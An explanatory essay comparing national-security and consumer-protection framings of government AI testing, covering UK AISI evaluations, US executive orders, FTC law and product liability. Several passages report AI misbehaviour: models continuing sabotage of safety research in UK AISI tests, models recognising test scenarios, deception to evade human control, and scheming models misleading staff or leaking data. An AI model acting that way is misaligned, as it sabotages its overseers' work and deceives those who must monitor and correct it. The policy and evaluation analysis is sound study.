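# How consumer-protection and national-security framings decide which AI risks get tested

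## What government testing of AI covers, and how two framings divide it

Governments test artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find out what harm the systems could do, but the laws and orders behind those tests have different purposes, or framings. Under the national-security framing, officials treat a powerful AI model as a source of threats to the state, because a hostile government or a criminal might use it for an attack. Under the consumer-protection framing, they treat it as a product that may deceive or injure the people who use it. The framing determines whose harm counts, what testers examine, who enforces the rules and who learns the results.

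### Three kinds of evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model, the trained software behind a chatbot or an automated agent. Testers give the model questions, tasks or a simulated situation, record what it does, and score it against a fixed standard, often the performance of human experts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, had studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems by the end of that year. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes methods ranging from question sets that a computer can mark to simulated computer networks in which a model works unaided. The institute also compares people who have AI help with people who do not. In one such study, non-experts were asked to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and those who used advanced models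 had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet.

Most of this work is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. In spring 2026, for example, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on multi-step simulated cyberattacks. The model completed one from end to end, the second model to do so, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. Testers want to find the model's upper limit, so they remove obstacles. UK AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026.

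A safeguard test leaves a model's protections on and measures how well they work. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), UK AISI defined misuse safeguards as the technical measures developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The institute's experts try to get past these safeguards and measure how much effort it takes. They found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but for certain kinds of malicious request, the effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

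Propensity evaluations test what a model does when it has a choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system tends to do, its propensity, from what it can do, its capability. In April 2026 UK AISI published an example, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Testers placed four of Anthropic's Claude models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company, then searched the records for sabotage. No model began any on its own. In a second test, the testers gave each model a work history in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, compared with 3% and 4% for two older models and none for Claude Opus 4.7.

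The clean result in the first test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. When the institute asked the models to distinguish its test scenarios from records of real use, all of them did so reliably.

Propensities are also awkward to put on a scale. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of ability in psychological testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

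P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. More ability never lowers the chance of success. A tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong, so the researchers multiply two curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the edges of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a system that is too reckless or too timid won't choose it. A legislator can use "more capable than X" as a legal threshold, but a threshold for a tendency is harder to set because the right amount varies from task to task.

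### Four questions that separate the framings

The table gives the typical answers under each framing.

| | National-security framing | Consumer-protection framing |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | The state, its infrastructure, and the public as the target of an attack | People who use the product or are subject to its decisions |
| What do testers examine? | Help with cyberattacks and weapons | Deception, injury, bias, loss of privacy |
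| Who enforces? | Security agencies, and departments with defence powers | Consumer agencies and courts |
| Who is told? | The government | In large part the public |

Real cases can fall under both framings. A cyberattack on a hospital can injure patients as well as threaten national security, and a fraud that works on one pensioner can become a security matter when a foreign intelligence service uses it on a million people. The framing determines which agency takes the case and what that agency looks for first.

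### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October that year, contains both framings. The first of its eight opening principles commits the government to testing AI and names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing risks. The fifth concerns Americans who use or buy AI products in their daily lives.

On whose harm counts, the security part of the order worked through a new legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". This was a model with broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition gave three examples of such performance:

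- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- making it possible to escape human control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding what is going on.

Consumer protection had its own section, "Protecting Consumers, Patients, Passengers, and Students", which covered the harms of fraud, discrimination, threats to privacy and errors in medical care.

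The two framings differed just as much in what testers were to examine. All three dangers in the security definition are capabilities. A model that could evade control met the definition even if it never showed an inclination to do so, and even if its developer had fitted safeguards. Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for measuring whether models can produce nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. On the consumer side, he wanted evidence about products in use. The Department of Health and Human Services was to work out how to assess AI-enabled medical tools before sale and how to check their performance afterwards against real-world data. It was also to set up a programme for tracing clinical errors to AI. A neighbouring section on civil rights encouraged financial regulators to make lenders check their underwriting models for bias. Such a check is effectively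 a propensity evaluation, since Romero-Alvarado and colleagues count bias as a propensity.

The two parts differed most in enforcement. For the security part, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct private industry for the national defence, and ordered the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential dual-use models. Until Commerce set the technical conditions, computing power served as a proxy for danger. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, since a cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

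The consumer section had no equivalent. It told the health, transport and education departments to draw up plans and guidance, but only "encouraged" the agencies that police consumer markets to act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, was "encouraged to consider" using its existing powers. This is because the order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, so its commands did not apply to them.

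The security part required companies to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model's weights (its parameters), how the companies protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Before official testing guidance existed, companies had to report any red-team tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The reporting section did not require any of this information to be published. On the consumer side, the health department was to collect incidents in a central repository and send its recommendations to hospitals and other providers.

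Evasion of human control therefore entered federal policy as a security matter, on the same list as nerve agents and network intrusion. In a 2023 commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre likewise called the three dangers potential national security risks, "all of which are somewhat speculative". NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, expressed that doubt only about evasion of human control, which it called an "as-yet speculative risk" in a report under the order.

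The danger was also less clearly covered in the guidance that followed. The first draft, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeated the order's whole definition, including evasion of control. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came from NIST's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. (The centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, in June 2025, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.) "Misuse" implies that a person is misusing the model, so a model that deceives its overseers with no wrongdoer behind it fits poorly under that title, even though it meets the order's definition.

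The second draft appeared in January 2025. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, Executive Order 14110. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) includes it in a list of 78 revocations and gives no reason specific to AI. In a second order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on 31 January, Trump called the earlier AI policies barriers to American innovation. He directed officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance".

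Revoking Biden's order weakened the national-security part more than the consumer-protection part. The FTC and similar agencies draw their powers from statutes, which a president cannot revoke, and Biden had only encouraged them to use those powers on AI. The reporting duty and the definition of a dual-use foundation model had depended on the order. The nearest successor to that definition is the "covered frontier model" in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the newer definition is based on cyber capabilities.

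### "Safety" and "security"

The words "safety" and "security" match the two framings only roughly, though people in these debates often use them as labels for the two. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, sensibly defines safety as the prevention of harm in general, as in aviation, and says security implies an adversary, as at an airport checkpoint. It adds that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both.

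Actual usage is less consistent than the rule. Axios reported in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) that experts agree "AI security" means protecting models from hacking, data theft and tampering, but they don't agree on what "AI safety" means. Some used it to mean reliability, such as a self-driving car stopping at red lights, while others included bias and deepfakes. The agreement about security does not extend to governments. UK AISI has "security" in its name, but it spends much of its effort on the danger that models pose to others and on subjects that involve no attacker, such as users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

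An institute's name is a poor guide to what it tests. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety under Biden's order, with "encoding alignment with human values" as its example, to AI security under Trump's. That is a fair description of Trump's order, but it fits the text of Biden's rather poorly, since the part headed "Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology" deals mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure.

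Governments and their critics have taken four main positions: test AI for national security, test it as a consumer product, cover both product safety and large-scale risk in one law, as the European Union has done, or create a separate legal category for catastrophic risk. They disagree about whether framing determines what testers examine, whether anyone can rely on secret and discretionary reviews, and who, if anyone, tests for AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

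## The case for testing AI as a national-security matter

People who want governments to test AI for national security argue from the size of the possible harm. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice hurts its customers one at a time, and a court can award them compensation afterwards. A model that helps someone spread a virus or shut down a power grid could hurt many people at once, and the attacker may be a foreign government that no court can reach. On this view, testers should give priority to checking whether a model could help attackers, and they should do this before the company releases it.

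In an early account of its methods, UK AISI said it concentrated its misuse tests on chemical, biological and cyber capabilities because the harms there "could be particularly large in scale". The Trump administration gave another reason in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Center for New American Security's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with staff comments. The plan argues that because American companies lead the field, the risks in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing American models therefore also helps officials anticipate what Chinese models will be able to do.

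Supporters of this case also argue that only governments have the knowledge to run some of these tests. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is dangerous, a tester has to know how such devices work, and governments keep much of that secret. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that federal nuclear experts had tested whether Anthropic's Claude would share sensitive nuclear information, and quoted an official who called such tests a "national security imperative". The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that in May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. Scale AI, which sells evaluations itself, concedes that agencies have expertise "that no outside evaluator can replicate".

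This argument is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for hacking, where private companies know a great deal. Anthropic, for example, judged its own Mythos model too dangerous for general release. Testers also need more than secret knowledge. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted, in *U.S. Secures Early Access to Frontier AI Models Amid Cybersecurity Alarms*, that agencies often lack the computing power and technical staff of the large companies. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the AI companies can't tell which threats are actionable, and that security officials lack the technical depth to separate new threats from familiar ones. His account supports including government experts on the testing team but does little to justify excluding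 everyone else.

Supporters also say that these harms are measurable, because testers can see whether a model broke into a test network, whereas people disagree about what counts as a fair lending decision. But as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a test sets only a lower bound on capability. A success shows that the model has the ability, but after a failure, someone with better tools or a cleverer set-up may still get it to succeed. Protections therefore have to cover more than testers saw, and nobody knows how much more. Nguyen gives the example of a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing and becomes a potent cyber tool once someone builds it into an automated system with access to real networks.

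The last argument is the political one that a narrow remit can survive a change of government. The US institute had supporters in both parties before Trump returned to office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the administration then targeted the institute in its mass firings of probationary staff, as Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported. Republican senators including Todd Young and Mike Rounds resisted gutting it, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). The institute continued under its new name, and the Action Plan gave it the lead in evaluating advanced models for national-security risks. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital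 role* had recommended a similar arrangement, a permanent agency for "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety.

One institute's survival is weak evidence for a general rule. The reporting duty in Biden's order was just as much a security measure, and it did not survive. The narrow remit seems to have protected an office that asks companies to cooperate, but it didn't protect a mandatory rule.

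### From deregulation to review

The Action Plan was mainly a deregulation programme. It called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and for reviewing FTC investigations begun under Biden, in case they unduly burdened AI innovation. By the summer of 2025, the administration had already made an exception for national-security testing, though this testing relied on partnership with the developers.

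The pressure for something more formal came from a single product, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software on its own. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, for fear of what bad actors might do with it, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that White House officials began drafting an order because of the risks from models like Mythos. Officials also could not treat this as one company's problem. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's co-author, notes that researchers had reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight systems, which anyone can download and modify.

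Under the draft executive order ready in May, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, led a last-minute push against it with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing that day. He said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

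He signed a narrower text on 2 June. It cut the 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had also pushed for a clause ruling out licences. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the episode as "a brief flirtation" with licensing by an administration that still had little appetite for regulating the industry.

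### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns cyber defence. Trump told agencies to strengthen their own networks within 30 days, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. He also wanted cyber tools to reach operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Ferren calls the whole order an attempt to create a "window of opportunity" when only defenders have the new capabilities.

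Section 3 covers the review of models. Trump first gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

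The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. Read strictly, the clause only lets the director set the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, take it to mean that the director also decides which models cross the threshold. The difference may not matter much, because only someone who knows a classified threshold can apply it.

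The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the text doesn't say 30 days before public release, though the period is often described that way. Trump did not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, and he set no consequence for a bad test result.

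The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump gave up little by including it, since he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. Biden had at least relied on the Defense Production Act for the reporting duty he imposed.

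Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses AI during a break-in to commit another crime. The three statutes it lists cover identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. These are the only penalties in the order, and they apply to people who use AI, not to the companies that build it. The clause mentions AI agents only as tools that someone employs, so it fits poorly if an agent breaks into a network that nobody told it to attack.

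### One danger in place of three

The table sets the order beside the security part of Biden's Executive Order 14110.

| | Biden's order, security part (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | National security, the economy, public health and safety | Government systems, critical infrastructure, American intellectual property |
| What do testers examine? | Help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
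| What brings a model in? | Computing power used in training, as an interim measure | A result above a classified threshold |
| Who enforces? | The Commerce Department, through compulsory reports | Nobody, as far as developers are concerned; prosecutors, against criminal users |
| Who is told? | The federal government | The federal government, and others as officials see fit |

Trump's order has one clear advantage, which is that officials measure the dangerous ability itself. Under Biden's order, a model that was very good at hacking could have stayed below the computing-power threshold if it took little computing power to train. The disadvantage of Trump's criterion is that a developer knows how much computing power it has used but can't know how its model compares with a secret threshold until it asks.

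The order's definition of a covered frontier model omits two of Biden's three dangers. The first is help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This remains part of government testing because the Action Plan still assigns it to CAISI, but a model that is superb at virology and mediocre at hacking isn't a covered frontier model, so the 30-day arrangement doesn't apply to it. The second is evasion of human control, which is missing from the whole order and isn't among the risks listed in the Action Plan's chapter on evaluating advanced models.

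Some people who share the national-security framing think this definition is too narrow. In Rosen and O'Brien's collection of reactions from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that welcomed the order, Theo Bearman argues that the definition should include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, as well as the ability to speed up AI research autonomously. He warns that the government may otherwise not see those risks until they materialise. Joe O'Brien worries about models that companies never release. Developers use their most capable systems internally first, sometimes for long periods, but the order ties government access to a planned release, so he wants the NSA to include internal models explicitly.

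The national-security framing didn't require cyber capability to be the only criterion. Weapons are as much a security matter as hacking, and Biden's order had put evasion of control in the same category. Cyber capability became the only criterion because it was what had alarmed officials that spring.

### Controllable for the government, untested for the public

Three days after signing the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaces a Biden memorandum and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national-security role. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The memorandum directs agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment and bring in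 the most advanced commercial models from several suppliers.

They must also make sure that any AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Together they are nearly the opposite of the third danger in Biden's order, because overseers can't properly monitor a model that deceives them, and so can't correct the behavior it hides.

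So the administration requires its own AI to have a quality that it doesn't test for in models sold to the public. Neither document explains the difference, but there are plausible reasons for it. Under the memorandum, the government is a customer and can set its terms by contract. It would need a law to impose the same condition on models sold to everyone else, and Trump had just promised not to create a licensing scheme.

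The government also has more to lose when it uses AI itself. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (when a model pursues aims it hides from the people in charge), warns that a scheming model in an intelligence agency could misrepresent facts to staff or leak confidential data. An official who thinks only about harm to the state will notice that danger first in the state's own systems.

"Control" in the memorandum covers the government's suppliers as well as the behaviour of AI systems. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to waive its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis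 that links the clause to that dispute.

A Semafor column of August 2026 offers a different defence of the gap. It argues that the real value of government review is a head start on cyber capabilities, and that no lab, nonprofit or agency can address the fear that people will lose control of AI. But if that justified leaving controllability out of public testing, it would equally justify not requiring military systems to be controllable. Testers can also learn something useful without certifying a model as safe, as when UK AISI's sabotage tests produced different figures for different Claude models.

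Government and public models are less separate than the two documents make them appear. The memorandum directs agencies to buy the same commercial models that companies sell to the public. The order encourages hospitals, banks and utilities to use covered frontier models for defence, but does not require the models to be controllable. O'Brien points out that defensive uses are often among the riskiest because they put AI agents close to critical systems. He also lists alignment and control among the problems researchers still have to solve.

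Even inside the government, the demand may be weaker than it sounds. The memorandum's main sentence on testing lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but not steerability or controllability. Those two appear as design requirements and research priorities, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were left to decide whether anyone would measure them when they drew up standard test methods over the following 120 days.

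### The cost of a 30-day wait

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warned in May 2026 that government checks before release could slow innovation to "the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Carvao (2026) quotes the remark, which predates the order, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. In March, Castro (2026) had already praised the administration in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* for recognising that America won't lead "by regulating from a place of fear". His warning reflects a worry that capabilities now change within months, so a slow review could take up much of a model's useful life, and competitors abroad wouldn't wait.

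The signed order addresses much of this objection. Review is voluntary, lasts 30 days at most and applies only to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Some free-market advocates had proposed something similar. The James Madison Institute endorsed Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's suggestion that companies share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Fox Business that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks".

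Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomes the order's treatment of AI as a security issue without a "federal permission slip" for every model. But in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, he warns that a voluntary process built on classified benchmarks could still become, in practice, a gatekeeping regime that slows innovation and favours established companies. His worry looked more realistic within weeks, when the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

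The usual reply to Castro is that security helps innovation. One contributor to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* compared security to a racing car's excellent brakes, which let it go faster. That argument holds only if the month's delay makes people safer, and Ferren doubts that it reliably will. He writes that finding flaws is often the easy part. School districts and water plants struggle to install the fixes, and the federal government has cut its own cybersecurity workforce. If defenders don't patch their systems during those 30 days, the delay will achieve very little.

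A shorter review wouldn't solve that problem, and it would make the tests worse. Bearman says outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and he wants agencies to use the full 30 days. Castro is right that delay has drawbacks, but a 30-day delay for a small number of models seems worthwhile, provided that the government puts as much effort into getting flaws fixed as into finding them.

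### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise a deeper objection, that thinking about AI in terms of security lowers the standard of safety. They wrote the paper at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. It focuses on the risk threshold, the level of exposure above which someone has to act. Their model is the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should calculate risks and society should decide, through its democratic institutions, which ones to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

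Engineers can turn a threshold of this kind into a requirement for a particular device. Suppose a dangerous situation arises d times a year and a protective system fails on a fraction p of those occasions. Accidents then happen at a rate of

f = d × p.

Safety standards grade protective systems by how likely they are to fail when needed. At the strictest level that Khlaaf and Myers West list, that probability is at most 1 in 10,000, so a hazard that arises once a year leads to an accident no more than about once in 10,000 years. At the lowest level, the probability can be as high as 1 in 10.

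Nobody has set thresholds like these for AI, they argue, and the industry has instead talked about an arms race with China. If losing that race is the worst outcome, almost any defect in the technology looks tolerable. They also accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of using the terms of safety engineering without their meaning, so that general capability evaluations replace tests of whether a system is fit for its purpose. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles gives a commander little evidence of whether it can pick out targets.

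Events since the paper appeared in April 2025 support part of this. Trump withdrew the May draft because of competition with China, and the review period then shrank by two-thirds. Nothing suggests that anyone had concluded in those twelve days that the models were less dangerous. The "covered frontier model" threshold determines which models officials look at, but not how much danger they should accept, so it isn't a risk threshold in Starr's sense. NSPM-11's emphasis on speed is also close to what Khlaaf and Myers West feared.

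Other parts of their argument are weaker. They called claims about AI capabilities speculative and unsubstantiated, which is hard to maintain about hacking after Mythos. NSPM-11 also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", an established military phrase for the kind of testing they say the government is abandoning.

Their criticism also applies better to some tests than to others. An army that buys a targeting system knows what the system is for, so it can set an acceptable failure rate and test against it. A criminal who uses a public model to attack a hospital has no specification, so officials who want to know what that criminal could achieve need a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. The result doesn't prove that the same model is safe to use in the hospital.

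## The case for testing AI as a consumer-protection matter

People who want governments to test AI as a consumer product argue that most of the harm it has already done has reached people through ordinary services, such as a chatbot that deepened a teenager's despair, a shop camera that mistook a customer for a thief, or a scoring program that turned down a tenant. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), which the Washington privacy group sent to the FTC, lists national security last among seven risks of unchecked AI development, after risks such as fraud, job discrimination and harassment.

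They also argue that the law is already in place. Congress banned deceptive business practices in 1938, and the ban covers software. Even the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which is wary of regulation, accepts that the FTC Act generally applies to AI companies. Every state also has its own consumer-protection statute, which its attorney general can enforce regardless of the president's views on AI. This makes the consumer framing more durable than Biden's reporting duty was.

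The remaining arguments concern openness and compensation. A lawsuit begins with a public complaint, and if it goes far enough, the company has to hand over internal documents and its executives have to testify. A bereaved parent can also win damages, but gets neither information nor compensation from a classified benchmark score or an agreement between a developer and the NSA.

Past harm is a good reason to test chatbots now, but not to neglect cyberattacks and weapons, because a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims to count. The argument from existing law is stronger, but it depends on which tests the law gives companies a reason to run.

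### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and each has its own legal test. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

A company that makes a factual claim about its product also needs a reasonable basis for it, a rule lawyers call substantiation. In practice, this means the company has to test what it advertises. Workado, for example, advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but in independent testing it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. In a joint comment to the FTC, the digital-rights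 groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) list both cases, along with others about facial recognition and weapons screening, as "meaningful consumer protection work".

However, a company can reduce its duty to test by promising less. ICLE reviewed the terms of six AI providers and found that all warn users about errors. OpenAI says accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users to confirm outputs independently. Deception law also misses dangers that advertisements don't mention. Companies don't tell customers that their chatbots can't help make a virus, so they have no such claim to substantiate.

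The FTC can find a practice unfair regardless of how the product was advertised. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The injury can be a small harm to many people, as EPIC notes, or a significant risk of concrete harm.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how consumer-protection law can create a duty to test. Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged customers. The FTC faulted the company for, among other things, failing to test or monitor the accuracy of the matches, and found that the injury fell especially on women and on Black, Asian and Latino shoppers. The FTC treated these shoppers as consumers even though they had not bought the software and may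 not have known it was in use.

The Rite Aid case also shows how late enforcement can come. The company used the system from 2012 to 2020, and the FTC did not file its complaint until December 2023. Section 5 does not require anyone to test a product, or show the results to an official, before selling it.

The FTC's penalties are weaker than its powers suggest. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way to recover customers' money directly in federal court. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, so injured people rely mostly on state law for a remedy.

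### Defective products

Most of that state law is product liability, under which a maker pays for injuries that a defective product causes. Courts in many states call a design defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. Some ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows plaintiffs to use either test.

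The first test weighs costs against risks. Judges often explain the idea with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 negligence case. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a chatbot company could add a feature that breaks off a role-play and offers a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. The feature costs $2 million a year. Without it, one user dies every two years on average, and a court values a death at $10 million. P × L is then $5 million a year, so the company should have added the feature.

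This calculation requires an estimate of P, which a company can get by testing. A company can't protect itself by choosing not to test. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of product liability, a summary of the law that many state courts follow, a seller is responsible for knowing whatever reasonable testing before sale would have revealed. The same rule applies to failure-to-warn claims, in which the plaintiff argues that the maker should have told users about a foreseeable danger.

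| Claim | What the FTC or the plaintiff must prove | What a company has reason to test |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Whether its advertised claims are true |
| Unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Errors and injuries among everyone the system affects |
| Design defect | In many states, a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Foreseeable uses and misuses, with and without added protections |
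| Failure to warn | A foreseeable danger that the maker didn't disclose | Dangers that users wouldn't expect |

The sum works for a death or a lost job but breaks down for very large harms. A company with assets worth A can't pay more than A, however much damage it does, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to compare B with only

P × min(L, A).

If a model helped someone start an epidemic that cost $1 trillion, a developer worth $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of the loss. It would therefore have too little reason to pay for precautions and tests. This seriously limits the consumer framing for harms this large, which is where the national-security framing is strongest.

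### The chatbot inquiry and the lawsuits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, partner or confidant. It wanted to know how these chatbots affect children and teenagers. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It also asked how the companies test for harmful effects before and after release, so the inquiry could produce the best public account yet of what developers check when AI is treated as a consumer-protection matter.

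The FTC does not appear to have published a report on its chatbot study. Its earlier study of social media companies, conducted under the same power, ran from December 2020 to September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot findings would come out in mid-2029, when hardly anyone would still be using the models they described.

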